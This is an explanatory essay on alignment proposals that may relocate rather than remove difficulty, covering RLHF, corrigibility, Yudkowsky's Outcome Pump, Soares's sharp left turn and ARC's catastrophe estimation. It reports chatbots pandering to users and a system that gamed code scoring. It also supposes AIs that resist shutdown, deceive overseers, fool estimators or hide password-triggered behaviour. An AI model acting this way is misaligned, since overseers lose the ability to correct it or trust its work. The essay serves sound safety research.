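# Alignment Proposals That Relocate the Difficulty Rather Than Remove It

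## What an alignment proposal promises and what it takes for granted

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers or users intend. A common definition covers a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. Most current work aims only at behaviour because, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, scientists still largely do not understand what goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

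An alignment proposal describes a method for reaching that aim. The method may be a training procedure, a mathematical model of how a machine should act when it is unsure what its user wants, an off switch with rules about when the machine must obey it, or a plan for dividing the checking between people and other AI systems. Some proposals come with experiments or proofs.

A number of alignment proposals reach their formal goal by assuming a component that is about as hard to get right as the original problem. For example, a system might be provably safe if it starts with a correct picture of what people want, but nobody knows how to supply that picture. Critics hold that such proposals only move the difficulty. *Shell games* (tsvibt, 2022) likens some alignment schemes to the street trick in which the ball is always under another shell. Defenders reply that many hard problems are solved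 by moving the difficulty somewhere more convenient. Deciding who is right about a particular proposal requires examining its parts.

### If A, then D

Most alignment proposals amount to a claim of the form "if A holds, then the system has property D." D is the desideratum, the stated property that the proposal is meant to guarantee. A is whatever has to be true for the argument to work.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard step in training chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The method promises a model that behaves harmlessly. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that it assumes the raters recognise good performance when they see it and the reward model represents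 their preferences faithfully. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the training can work as designed and still not produce a harmless model.

Relying on assumptions is not a flaw in itself, since every proof does so. Dung and Mai hold that every safety technique has conditions in which it may fail. Some researchers state their assumptions openly. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), a framework for estimating how well a system's conduct fits human values, makes all of its results conditional on the scenarios it simulates, the human involvement it models and the range of values it considers. If these are wrong, its figures are only "bounds under stated assumptions". This is a modest claim, but critics can dispute the specific assumptions behind it.

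Some items in A matter more than others. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a method developed in the US military, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and treats its vulnerability as a separate matter. His example is a dinner for two. The other person's availability is load-bearing on any occasion, but it is uncertain for a first date and fairly safe for a spouse's birthday. The dangerous assumption may be one the planner never wrote down, such as that the guest likes seafood. In an alignment proposal, a load-bearing component is a part that the proposal assumes will work and without which D no longer follows. The human rater is load-bearing in this sense, but the software the rater types in is not.

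D needs as much care as A. Corrigibility, for instance, is the property of accepting correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term in *Corrigibility* for a system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist, and made the idea precise by listing desiderata for an agent with a shutdown button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) restates three of them as requirements that the agent's objective give it reason to shut down when someone presses the button, no reason to prevent the press, and no reason to cause it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the last requirement, since an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe may be helping people.

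A proof of D can be flawless even if D is the wrong thing to ask for. The result "If A, then D" is a form of verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification. Engineers distinguish this from validation, which means making sure that the specification meets the needs of the people it affects.

### Rewards, priors and expected value

Three more terms turn up in nearly every formal proposal, and a travel-booking assistant is enough to explain them.

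A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose the assistant's reward is 10 for booking the kind of flight the user wants and 2 for any other flight. The assistant doesn't know whether this user cares more about price or speed. Suppose its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, is 70% for price and 30% for speed. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. This is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 for the cheap flight and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 for the fast one, so the assistant books the cheap flight. If the user then complains about a nine-hour layover, the assistant raises its probability for speed, and next time the fast flight may have the higher expected value.

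Suppose the user wants to go by train, but the prior gave that possibility a probability of zero. No complaint can raise it, because updating on evidence multiplies the old probability by some factor, and zero times anything is zero. The assistant will keep treating every complaint as evidence about price or speed. This mismatch between what a system's model assumes and what is true is called misspecification.

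Reward functions go wrong in the same way, and not only in toy cases. The score can rise without an improvement in what it is meant to measure. *The Singapore Consensus* describes chatbots that learned to pander to users' opinions because their training rewarded what users approved of. It also describes a system that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without solving the problems.

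### The wish machine and its regret button

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary "Outcome Pump", a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Its user can also set a "future function", which gives each outcome its own probability of a reset. If heads brings a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will come up tails at odds of 99 to 1. The Pump has no mind and only makes some futures more likely than others.

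In the story, a fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of her for its scanner to match and defines the future function so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she is from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre of the building.

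The manufacturer has provided for accidents of this sort. On the side of the Pump is an Emergency Regret Button, and every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it. The reasoning behind the button goes like this:

1. A wish may have terrible results that the user did not foresee.
2. A user who sees a terrible result will press the button.
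3. Futures in which the user presses the button almost never survive the resets.
4. Therefore the futures that do survive are ones the user does not regret.

The button looks like a general repair because the user only has to notice what goes wrong, not foresee it. But the Pump responds to presses, not regret, and only step 2 connects the two. In the story, a burning beam falls and crushes the user when they have barely begun to reach for the button. Nobody has pressed it and the mother is far from the building, so that future scores very well.

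Some made-up numbers show how much the button helps. Suppose that after an explosion the user lives to press the button 99 times in 100 and otherwise dies first. Suppose too that half of all explosion futures would survive the resets if there were no button, and that a press cuts that chance to one in a million. Futures with a living user then have a weight of 0.99 × 0.000001, and futures with a dead one 0.01 × 0.5. Among the explosion futures that survive, dead users outnumber living ones by about 5,000 to 1, whereas without the button the living would outnumber the dead by 99 to 1. The button still makes explosions about a hundred times rarer relative to ordinary rescues, because the user dies before pressing it only 1 time in 100. If the future function favoured explosions over rescues by more than a hundred to one without the button, an explosion remains the more likely result.

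In the form given earlier, D is "the Pump brings about nothing the user would regret" and A is "the user presses the button whenever there is something to regret". For A to hold, the user must be alive, conscious and within reach of the button, must know what has happened, and must judge it correctly. These conditions are reasonable to expect with an ordinary appliance, but they are the weak point of a device that selects futures by whether anyone presses a button, because a future in which one of them fails is not penalized.

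One could reverse the button, so that time resets unless the user presses it to approve the result. A dead user can't approve anything, which solves the problem of the beam. But this design assumes that a press means informed approval, so it allows futures in which the user is mistaken about the result or someone else presses the button. It may well be better than the original, but it still depends on the person pressing the button.

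Yudkowsky considers patching the wish instead. If the wish forbids the Pump to scatter the building, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He concludes that "the only safe genie is a genie that shares all your judgment criteria", and that wishing is superfluous with such a genie. He exempts genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. The exemption matters because a weak device with a rough wish and a working button might serve well enough. The example bears on how much one would have to get an advanced AI to want. In a note he added in May 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that the example itself is not about an AI and does not imply that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values.

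### Reduction and relocation

To reduce a problem is to replace it with another whose solution would solve the first. A reduction is useful when the new problem is easier, and cryptography has relied on useful reductions for decades. Damgård explains in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* that cryptographers prove that any efficient attack on a system would yield an efficient method for solving some mathematical problem that everyone believes to be hard. They rarely prove outright that the system is secure, and nobody has proved that the mathematical problem is hard, but the reduction is still worth having because it rules out attacks that bypass the problem. An early version of one widely used encryption standard fell to such an attack, which a reduction would have ruled out.

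Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, observe that a security proof is only as good as its assumptions, and they want those assumptions to be independent of the system being examined. Otherwise the result may be little more than what Damgård calls "secure under the assumption that it is secure". The comparison with alignment is limited because a cryptographer's assumption is usually a mathematical statement, while an alignment proposal often depends on something that someone has to build or find, such as a reliable judge. Calling that part of the problem "easier" therefore has to mean that it is easier to get right in practice.

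When a proposal swaps D for A, then, the exchange can turn out in three ways.

*A is easier than D.* The proposal is a useful reduction, and whoever supplies A has made real progress.

A proposal relocates the difficulty when it delivers what it promises by assuming a component that is about as hard to get right as the original problem. A pure case is a wish machine that is safe provided it shares all of its owner's values.

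*A is harder than D.* Here the proposal makes the problem harder, at least on paper. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, suggests giving AI systems absolute duties, including duties not to interfere with the shutdown button and to comply when someone presses it. He says that this "reduces corrigibility to the more general task of alignment", since a system would look for loopholes and designers would have to specify the duties precisely and train them in. People want corrigibility largely as a safeguard in case alignment fails, so a scheme that needs alignment first seems to defeat much of the purpose. But two narrow duties may be much easier to instil than the whole of human values, so his phrase perhaps makes the proposal sound weaker than it is. A clearer case is a well-known model in which a machine accepts shutdown because it is unsure what its human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation*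 (2025) objects that the result depends on the machine already trying to serve that human's interests, which is itself "a difficult open problem".

Besides how difficult a component is to get right, it matters how much error it can tolerate and whether anyone can check it before relying on it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) grants that some part of a system must work for a shutdown button to work, but objects to a button that fails if the designers have made any critical error in the prior, the reward function or anything else. A component that has to be perfect is much worse to depend on than one that has to be roughly right. Testers can check human raters by giving them questions with known answers. But even if an Outcome Pump's regret button worked on a thousand coin tosses, its owner would learn nothing about whether it would work for falling beams.

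There are therefore three questions to ask about any component a proposal depends on: whether it is easier to get right than the original problem, whether the guarantee still holds if the component has small errors, and whether people can check it before use. Five components in particular have this role in well-known alignment proposals. They are a prior over human preferences, a button that is supposed to stop the machine, a judge who decides which of two AI systems is right, a model of the world in which a proof of safety holds, and future AI systems that are meant to finish the alignment research people have not.

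## The case that many proposals only move the hard part

Critics of alignment proposals often compare them to perpetual-motion machines. In *Shell games*, tsvibt (the pen name of the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen) works through Bhaskara's wheel, a medieval design with weighted bars around its rim. The bars extend on the side of the wheel that is going down and fold in on the side that is going up. A bar that reaches further from the centre pulls harder, so the wheel should turn for ever. A sceptic asks the inventor where the work comes from, and the exchange goes roughly like this:

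| The inventor's answer | The sceptic's next objection |
|---|---|
| The bars on the way down pull up the bars on the other side, because they extend further. | Something has to extend them. |
| The wheel's momentum flips each bar outwards. | The flip lifts small weights, which takes energy out of the wheel. |
| The weights could slide straight out sideways, which takes almost no energy. | If they hang on a pivot, they will fall back and add no pull. |
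| They stay fixed once they are out. | They have to come back in, and at the bottom of the wheel that means pushing them upwards. |
| They come back in when the slider is horizontal again. | By then the wheel has already lifted them part of the way while they pulled against it. |
| A ramp at the bottom lifts them. | The ramp pushes back on the wheel. |

Each answer deals with the previous objection, and the two could go on like this for a long time. A physics argument is quicker. After a full turn, every weight is back at its starting height, so gravity has done no net work on it, whatever route it took. The wheel gains no energy to make up for friction, so it stops. Someone who knows this can reject the design without finding the faulty part.

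Nobody has shown that alignment proposals can only move the difficulty and never remove it. In a friendly review beneath tsvibt's post, a reader notes that a deep principle can refute a whole range of designs at once, but a cute analogy proves little, and any particular proposal may be free of the fault. Yudkowsky has tried to supply something closer to a general principle. He argues that if people play several superintelligent systems off against each other, no component of the arrangement wants humanity to live happily ever after, and so it won't happen. But an arrangement can produce a good result that few of its members are aiming for. A city gets its bread every morning although few of the bakers have the city's welfare in mind. To show that nobody could arrange AI systems to similar effect, Yudkowsky needs a further argument about what happens when the systems are much smarter than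 the people arranging them.

### Hidden power and hidden understanding

An alignment scheme can hide the source of its large effects on the world. Suppose a company builds a powerful AI system from three weak programs. One only suggests plans, one only scores them, and one only carries out the highest-scoring plan. The company can truthfully say that each program does little by itself. But together, they search for high-scoring plans and execute them, and we can't tell from a description of the parts what sort of plan will score highest.

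tsvibt has no objection to building strong systems out of weak parts, since brains consist of neurons. The mistake is to infer that the whole is safe because each part is weak. At some point the system has to work out how to change the world on a large scale, and until the designers understand where that happens, they can't say what the system is aligned to.

A scheme can also obscure where a system's new understanding comes from. A system that does very novel work has to understand things that were not in its original instructions. Its designer may say that training teaches it to use its understanding in ways people would like, without saying when that understanding arrives. If it arrives after training, while people are using the system, the designer is also assuming that large discoveries won't change the system's aims. If it arrives during training, the training procedure had to find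 it without access to the situations the system would later face, and a partly trained system capable of that may no longer be harmless. A designer who stays vague about the timing can answer worries about one stage by pointing to the other. tsvibt allows that a visibly safe search program might find the crucial understanding first, but regards this as an open problem and thinks solving it would be a large advance.

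tsvibt suggests catching such moves with five questions about where a system's work, understanding and direction come from, but concedes that a good idea might lack fixed answers to them. In some buildings, different beams bear the load depending on where people put heavy objects. An engineer can still certify such a building by checking each beam against the worst arrangement it could face. Similarly, a missing answer is a reason to ask for a different analysis of a proposal rather than to reject it.

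Ngo (2022), in *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, similarly asked anyone who proposes an alignment technique to be explicit about where the hard work happens. In machine learning, loosely directed exploration often brings measurable improvements, but Ngo thinks that in alignment it leads to deceptively appealing proposals. Eric Drexler, whose idea of dividing AI into separate services Ngo had criticised, replied that the question was a mistake. He said that alignment is engineering, and that engineers reached space, and went from vacuum tubes to nanoscale electronics, by improving and combining many components without a special insight. That seems fair as history, but rocket engineers could measure the thrust and mass of each stage before launch. Without comparable measurements, saying that the components will add up sounds rather like the inventor's answer about the ramp.

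tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, repeated the warning in November 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the things people can do.) The advice is to invent proposals and then try hard to break them, and beginners should practise on complete proposals, because otherwise "you won't learn about shell games". A component can pass every test if whatever it lacks is officially some other component's job. tsvibt says openly that the post gives no evidence for its recommendations, and offers about a decade of work on the problem as the only credential.

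### The sharp left turn

The perpetual-motion comparison gives critics a way to examine a proposal but doesn't identify what the proposal is missing. Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, proposes an answer in *A central AI alignment problem*. He argues that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. He expects that at some point a system will start to work very well in domains far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment will not survive it. The system need not rewrite itself for this to happen, just as humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

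He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies all of them. Enough training on almost any mixture of tasks therefore pushes a system towards general competence, but no similar force pulls it towards the aims its designers prefer. A competent system also has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its aims are, since it can't achieve much once it is off.

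Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in many video games. The AI pursues goals that the operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI suddenly becomes much more capable. The training that made its beliefs more accurate still works in the new situations, but the training that made it accept removal doesn't. The AI starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive people when deception is useful.

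The main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more copies of their genes, which led to humans feeling hunger and enjoying sex. People now understand genetic fitness, but they haven't adopted it as their aim, and many use condoms to have sex without having children.

Evolution is a single case, and comparing it to AI training is open to dispute. Evolution shaped brains through genes and never trained anybody's values directly, whereas AI developers choose the training data and can correct behaviour as a model learns. One person's upbringing may be a better comparison. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not get rid of dogs if they became very powerful, which suggests that learned values can be more stable than the condom example implies. Soares grants that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection had. He thinks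 the problem is about as hard as mastering other scientific fields, not extraordinarily hard, and he complains that almost nobody is trying to solve it.

### Truthful machines, knowledge readers and separate services

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares discusses this problem in about a dozen research plans, mostly through imaginary dialogues with the people behind them.

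One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares asks how the truthfulness gets into the system and what keeps it there after the sharp left turn. He compares this to building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, as carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice, and the diamond-maker doesn't have to accept correction. Even so, he says, people have basically no idea how to keep a highly capable system working towards diamond. Truthfulness is a much harder target, because its definition has to cover what the operators believe, what the machine may honestly leave out, and which ways of translating its alien concepts into human terms would count as manipulation. A designer who assumes a truthful machine has therefore assumed a solution to the diamond problem and to these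 further problems.

Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano worked on a plan called eliciting latent knowledge. Here the designers train an additional AI system, the "head", to report what the main system knows. If the main system begins to contemplate deception, the head reveals it, and further training removes the tendency. Soares sees two obstacles:

- The main system may get its new abilities from something other than training, much as people got their technology from culture and not from their genes. More training may then be too slow or too clumsy to correct it.
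- Its concepts may outrun the head. Soares imagines scientists who scan mammal brains all the way through evolution and become good at reading the visual cortex, until one species invents abstract mathematics and their tools stop being much use.

Of all Soares's cases, this one looks most like Bhaskara's wheel. The head protects people only while it keeps up, but by then it has become a highly capable system itself. The designers have to explain why its reports stay honest, which is the problem of truthful AI again.

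Drexler describes separate AI services, none of which would have its own goals for the future. Soares argues that if none of the services is generally intelligent, they will be too weak to matter, and if one is, it will bring the whole alignment problem with it. Drexler replied to a similar criticism from Ngo that he never put services forward as a solution to alignment. He meant that alignment problems would arise in a different setting from the one people usually imagine, where some would be easier and others harder.

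Truthful AI and the knowledge-reading head both depend on someone already being able to point a very capable system at a chosen concept, such as truth or accurate reporting, and keep it pointed there. Soares considers this the central problem, so he thinks the designers have assumed what they needed to supply. This criticism applies less to the services plan, which rests on the hope that narrow systems can do enough to make the dangerous kind unnecessary. Soares himself describes that plan as an attempt to route around the problem.

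By Soares's count, at least nine approaches either assume the key problem away or hope to avoid it, and four or five attack some part of it. He credits an approach with attacking the problem even if he expects it to fail. John Wentworth, for example, studies whether even an alien mind would share a common format for concepts. Soares expects this research to fail, but he approves of it because success would solve a large piece of the problem. About three of the other approaches he credits had support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He explains that the institute funds, or offers to fund, most of the researchers who meet his standard. That explanation is reasonable, but the count is still one institute's view of the field.

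### Which part is the hard part?

Wentworth has a similar complaint about how his colleagues choose their projects. In his ranking, the most common way of avoiding the hard parts is to leave them to some future AI and try to align only that. The second is to argue that there is no time to solve them, and to carry on as if alignment were possible without them. The third is to recruit other people to the field in the hope that they will solve them. He admits that these summaries are not the most charitable, and the ranking is based on his impressions, not a survey. His complaint is reasonable, because the hard part is still unsolved when a workaround fails. He thinks this explains why alignment research so rarely builds on earlier work in the field.

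One reply to Wentworth is that machine learning is itself a workaround. Engineers who could not write down how to recognise a face trained a network to do it, and it didn't matter that they had skipped the hard part. It would matter more if they needed to know what the network had learned, as they may in alignment.

To say that a proposal only moves the hard part, a critic has to know what the hard part is, and critics don't fully agree on this. Wentworth thinks the hard parts are understanding agency in general and what goes on inside trained networks, and he considers it debatable whether learning human values is another. Soares thinks the main difficulty is aiming a powerful system at anything at all, and that choosing the target is easier. These views overlap, but a project could tackle one person's hard part without addressing the other's.

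In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner thinks that researchers have created some of the difficulty by dividing alignment into outer and inner parts. Outer alignment means finding an objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Turner argues that each part may be harder than alignment itself, even though the division appears to simplify the problem.

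For the outer half, the objective might be the number of diamonds that a very smart person would expect from a plan. A system that adopted this objective perfectly would want high estimates, not diamonds, so it would look for plans that fool the estimator. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any objective of this kind, because the range of possible plans is enormous, real tasks have unclear boundaries, and the system searching for plans is superintelligent. The designers would need an estimator that can withstand the system's attempts to fool it. Turner compares this to making a superintelligent sociopath who cares only about toasters, then arranging the world so that it can only get toasters by making diamonds.

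On the inner half, Turner says that nobody has ever seen a mind devoted completely to one grading rule. The brain's reward circuits shape what people value, but people don't end up caring only about what those circuits measure. Yet humans are the only known case in which human-compatible values have developed. Turner concludes that a training signal works like a chisel, which doesn't have to resemble the statue, and that designers should use it to build the values they want instead of looking for a perfect objective. His criticism is of plans that need both a flawless grader and a system devoted to it, and he accepts that the terms "inner" and "outer" have other uses.

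Nobody has specified a safe objective even for making diamonds, or for copying one strawberry and then stopping. Soares takes this as a sign of how hard it is to aim a capable AI at a goal. Turner thinks people have been aiming in the wrong way, and that these failures are little evidence of how hard it is to shape a system's values through training. If Turner is right, critics have faulted some proposals for avoiding a problem that nobody needs to solve.

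But Turner's version may also only move the difficulty. He had hoped readers would see that people could control what a network learns through its rewards "if we knew what we were doing". The chisel may be a better picture of training than the two-part division, and it could suggest better experiments, but somebody still has to find out which rewards produce which values, and whether those values last as the system becomes more capable.

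### Replies from the people criticised

Soares warns that the people in his dialogues are imaginary, and that he has probably misunderstood their plans or made them sound more stupid than they are. He checked only a few of the dialogues with the researchers concerned.

Some of the researchers objected. In a comment on *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Soares had cast as the advocate of truthful AI, wrote that the project had never tried to solve the hard part of alignment. It aimed to build an institution that might help society face hard problems, and to attract talented people who would otherwise not work on anything related. He called asking a truthful AI about its plots "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan". One of the researchers behind the knowledge-reading head similarly said that the head was an ingredient for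 a different part of the problem, and that nobody should rely on it to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive.

These replies weaken the charge that the proposals only move the difficulty, since Cotton-Barratt, for one, had not promised an aligned AI. They do not answer Soares's other complaint, that too few people work on the central problem. Cotton-Barratt accepted that he was not working on it. He said he could not see the hard part clearly, and feared that working on it too early would produce work that missed the point.

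Quoting people directly didn't prevent misunderstandings either. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman asked Soares to use their words, and he did. He thought their plan was mostly about getting image classifiers to ask people for labels when the data are ambiguous. Armstrong replied that this was a minor feature he had repeatedly tried to play down. His main aim was to have an AI generate many possible extensions of its training goals, including some that humanity could survive, and then select among them. Soares might well ask what makes the selection reliable, but that is a different objection from the one he made.

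Rohin Shah, another of the imagined opponents, agreed that his preferred approaches do little about a sharp left turn. He thinks one is unlikely and prefers to work on the situations he does expect. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20% and thought Soares was overconfident. If Ngo's estimate is right, a plan that fails in a sharp left turn could still work in most futures, but a 20% chance of disaster is enough reason for some people to work on that case. Christiano wants concrete examples of machine reasoning that would defeat his approach.

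It is hard to say what evidence would settle the matter. Soares holds that a model's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence either way, because he expects models to give such answers before the sharp left turn too. He admits the "inconvenient property" that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Soares and Yudkowsky, and complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer. They have a stake in the dispute, because their critics say the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world.

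Soares named some things that could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence and AI systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. But he could not specify the thresholds and only hoped to recognise them when he saw them, so it is difficult to count AI progress since 2022 as evidence for or against his view.

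## The case that moving the hard part can be progress

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. He prefers to work on difficulties defined clearly enough to test ideas against, and he accepts that solving them may leave others unsolved. On this view, moving a difficulty is often a step towards solving it. Researchers can replace a vague problem with a more precise one, or build an imperfect system and repair whatever goes wrong.

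### Trading a vague problem for a concrete one

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method produces such an AI depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as how larger networks will generalise. Christiano therefore looks for a method that would work however those facts turn out, and he rejects any method if he can describe a plausible way it could fail.

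He grants that this higher standard may be impossible to meet, but he thinks it could make the research easier. Imagining one way a method could fail is quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Simple imaginary cases are also enough to work with, since a method meant for the worst case has to handle them too.

For example, suppose an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, and picks the plan whose predicted video people like best. If it understands the world better than they do, it may pick a plan that tampers with the cameras. The designers could add AI assistants to point out consequences that people have missed. But the tampering may happen out of view, inside a computer, and the assistants may be unable to find out what the main AI knows about it. The worry that an AI might deceive people has become a question about how to extract one piece of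 information from a trained model. The difficulty has moved twice and nobody has solved it, but researchers can build small versions of the new problem and test ideas on them.

Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. He argues that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or clearly understand why they can't. If worst-case alignment is impossible, he hopes to find a simple situation that shows why.

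Christiano admits that his estimate comes from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and readers disputed one of them, that egregious misalignment is a strange failure that designers should be able to avoid. One reader defended him by pointing out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet nobody expects a new bridge to fall down. A critic replied that this assumes somebody can sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. Five years later, Christiano was still cautious and thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November.

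### What "concrete" means

Christiano defended his approach in a comment on Soares's survey of research plans. He recommended finding the hardest concrete difficulties that people can understand and working on those, even if none of them is the whole problem and people vaguely sense that more will turn up. He would not become too pessimistic about a direction before seeing fairly concretely where it gets stuck.

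In what he called an uncharitable summary, John Wentworth said Christiano simply assumes that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem is not the hard part. If it is the hard part, Wentworth argued, Christiano's approach automatically fails. He saw no reason to expect progress on the clear parts of the problem to bring progress on the unclear ones.

Christiano replied that a difficulty can be concrete without being formalised. In his sense, it is concrete if people can discuss examples of it, explain how it defeats particular approaches, and say where it will appear when they break the problem into parts. They should also be willing to change their minds if it doesn't appear there. The sharp left turn could pass this test if researchers had examined many plausible approaches, seen them all fail, and introduced the idea to capture what the failures had in common. Christiano said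 he didn't yet see such a pattern. Wentworth called this a good reply and said he basically accepted it.

The reply shows that ARC doesn't limit itself to problems it can already state formally, but not that solving the concrete difficulties will solve the whole problem. Christiano claimed only that solving them is a useful way to make progress and learn general lessons. Another commenter pointed out that Wentworth's approach also carries a risk, because someone who insists on making the hard part concrete first could spend forever on a part that doesn't exist.

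### How cryptographers chose their assumptions

Christiano sees cryptography as an encouraging precedent. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) recounts that for a long time, some people designed ciphers and others broke them, without any formal analysis. Edgar Allan Poe concluded that human ingenuity could break any cipher it could devise.

*Breaking provably secure systems* (Lipton, 2010) describes a scheme that Ron Rivest and his colleagues proposed for playing poker at a distance, using encrypted numbers as cards. Lipton noticed that the encryption preserved whether each number was a quadratic residue (a number that leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by a fixed number). A dealer could use this to control who got the aces. Rivest promptly sent back a fix that stopped the dealer from cheating, but the other player could still learn a few bits about the dealer's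 hand, which is enough to win in the long run.

So far, the story resembles the repairs to Bhaskara's wheel. Shortly afterwards, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it would mean for a cipher to leak nothing. Roughly, seeing the encrypted message should not help an eavesdropper with realistic computing power work out anything more about its contents. They built a cipher that meets this definition, provided it is hard to recognise quadratic residues when the fixed number is the product of two large unknown primes. An attacker would now have to detect the same kind of property that Lipton had exploited.

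Goldwasser and Micali had moved the difficulty into arithmetic without removing it, but arithmetic is a much better place for it. The assumption concerns only numbers, so mathematicians with no interest in a particular cipher can attack it. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) calls such assumptions "separable", because their truth doesn't depend on any practical application. A successful attack is also easy to demonstrate, since anyone who factors a large number can publish the prime factors for others to multiply. Many systems depend on the same few assumptions, so many people have tried to break them, and their failures are evidence that the assumptions hold.

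Cryptographers don't always meet this standard. Goldwasser and Kalai wrote their position paper in response to a sharp increase in new assumptions, many of them complex to define and hard to untangle from the systems that used them. They built on Moni Naor's classification of assumptions by how easily someone could show them to be false. Oded Goldreich, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, wants theorists to stop writing "we have P" when they mean "we have P, assuming A". He also thinks a proof in an idealised model is only a sanity check for theorists, because a design that fails in the model is certainly bad, but one that passes may be bad too.

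The comparison with cryptography should not make anyone too confident about alignment. As *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* points out, a hardness assumption is only of interest because of a further assumption about how capable the attackers are. Cryptographers can make a reasonable guess about attackers' capabilities, but in alignment the attacker may be a system cleverer than everyone who has tested the defence. When a reader asked Christiano why cryptography didn't make him more pessimistic, he answered that for almost any practical system, he would expect to quickly find possible attacks that the security proof doesn't rule out. As he understood it, people don't expect the proofs to cover every attack.

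### Catastrophe as an estimation problem

ARC is now attempting a similar exchange. It treats "how often will this model cause a catastrophe?" as a question about an average.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a model M that turns an input x into an output M(x), and a detector C that gives catastrophic outputs a 1 and all others a 0. If D is the distribution of inputs, the rate of catastrophe is the expected value

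E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

Trainers would search for inputs that raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe and at the same time adjust the model to lower it. The obvious way to estimate this probability is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but this takes around 10¹⁸ runs if a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs.

Using knowledge of how the model works may be much quicker. In ARC's example, the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions hold, each true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the rate is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it. But if one rare trigger, such as a secret password, makes all three conditions true at once, they are not independent, and the rate could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

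ARC therefore needs a reliable way to reason from a network's structure. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network there is an algorithm that uses the structure to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling. Averaging N random outputs gives an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the outputs. The algorithm must match or beat that error in roughly the time it takes to run the network N times. It may use an explanation of the network's structure, but the explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters.

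The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic algorithm gives 100/2ⁿ and goes higher only if given a reason why the other outputs should also be 1. ARC insists on this because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that testers try.

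ARC's first statement of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. The current version requires the algorithm to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. Loopholes like this are much easier to find and close in a precise statement than in a general hope of understanding neural networks.

There has been progress on simple cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network, with randomly chosen weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that are competitive with sampling on random logic problems and some random matrix problems. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

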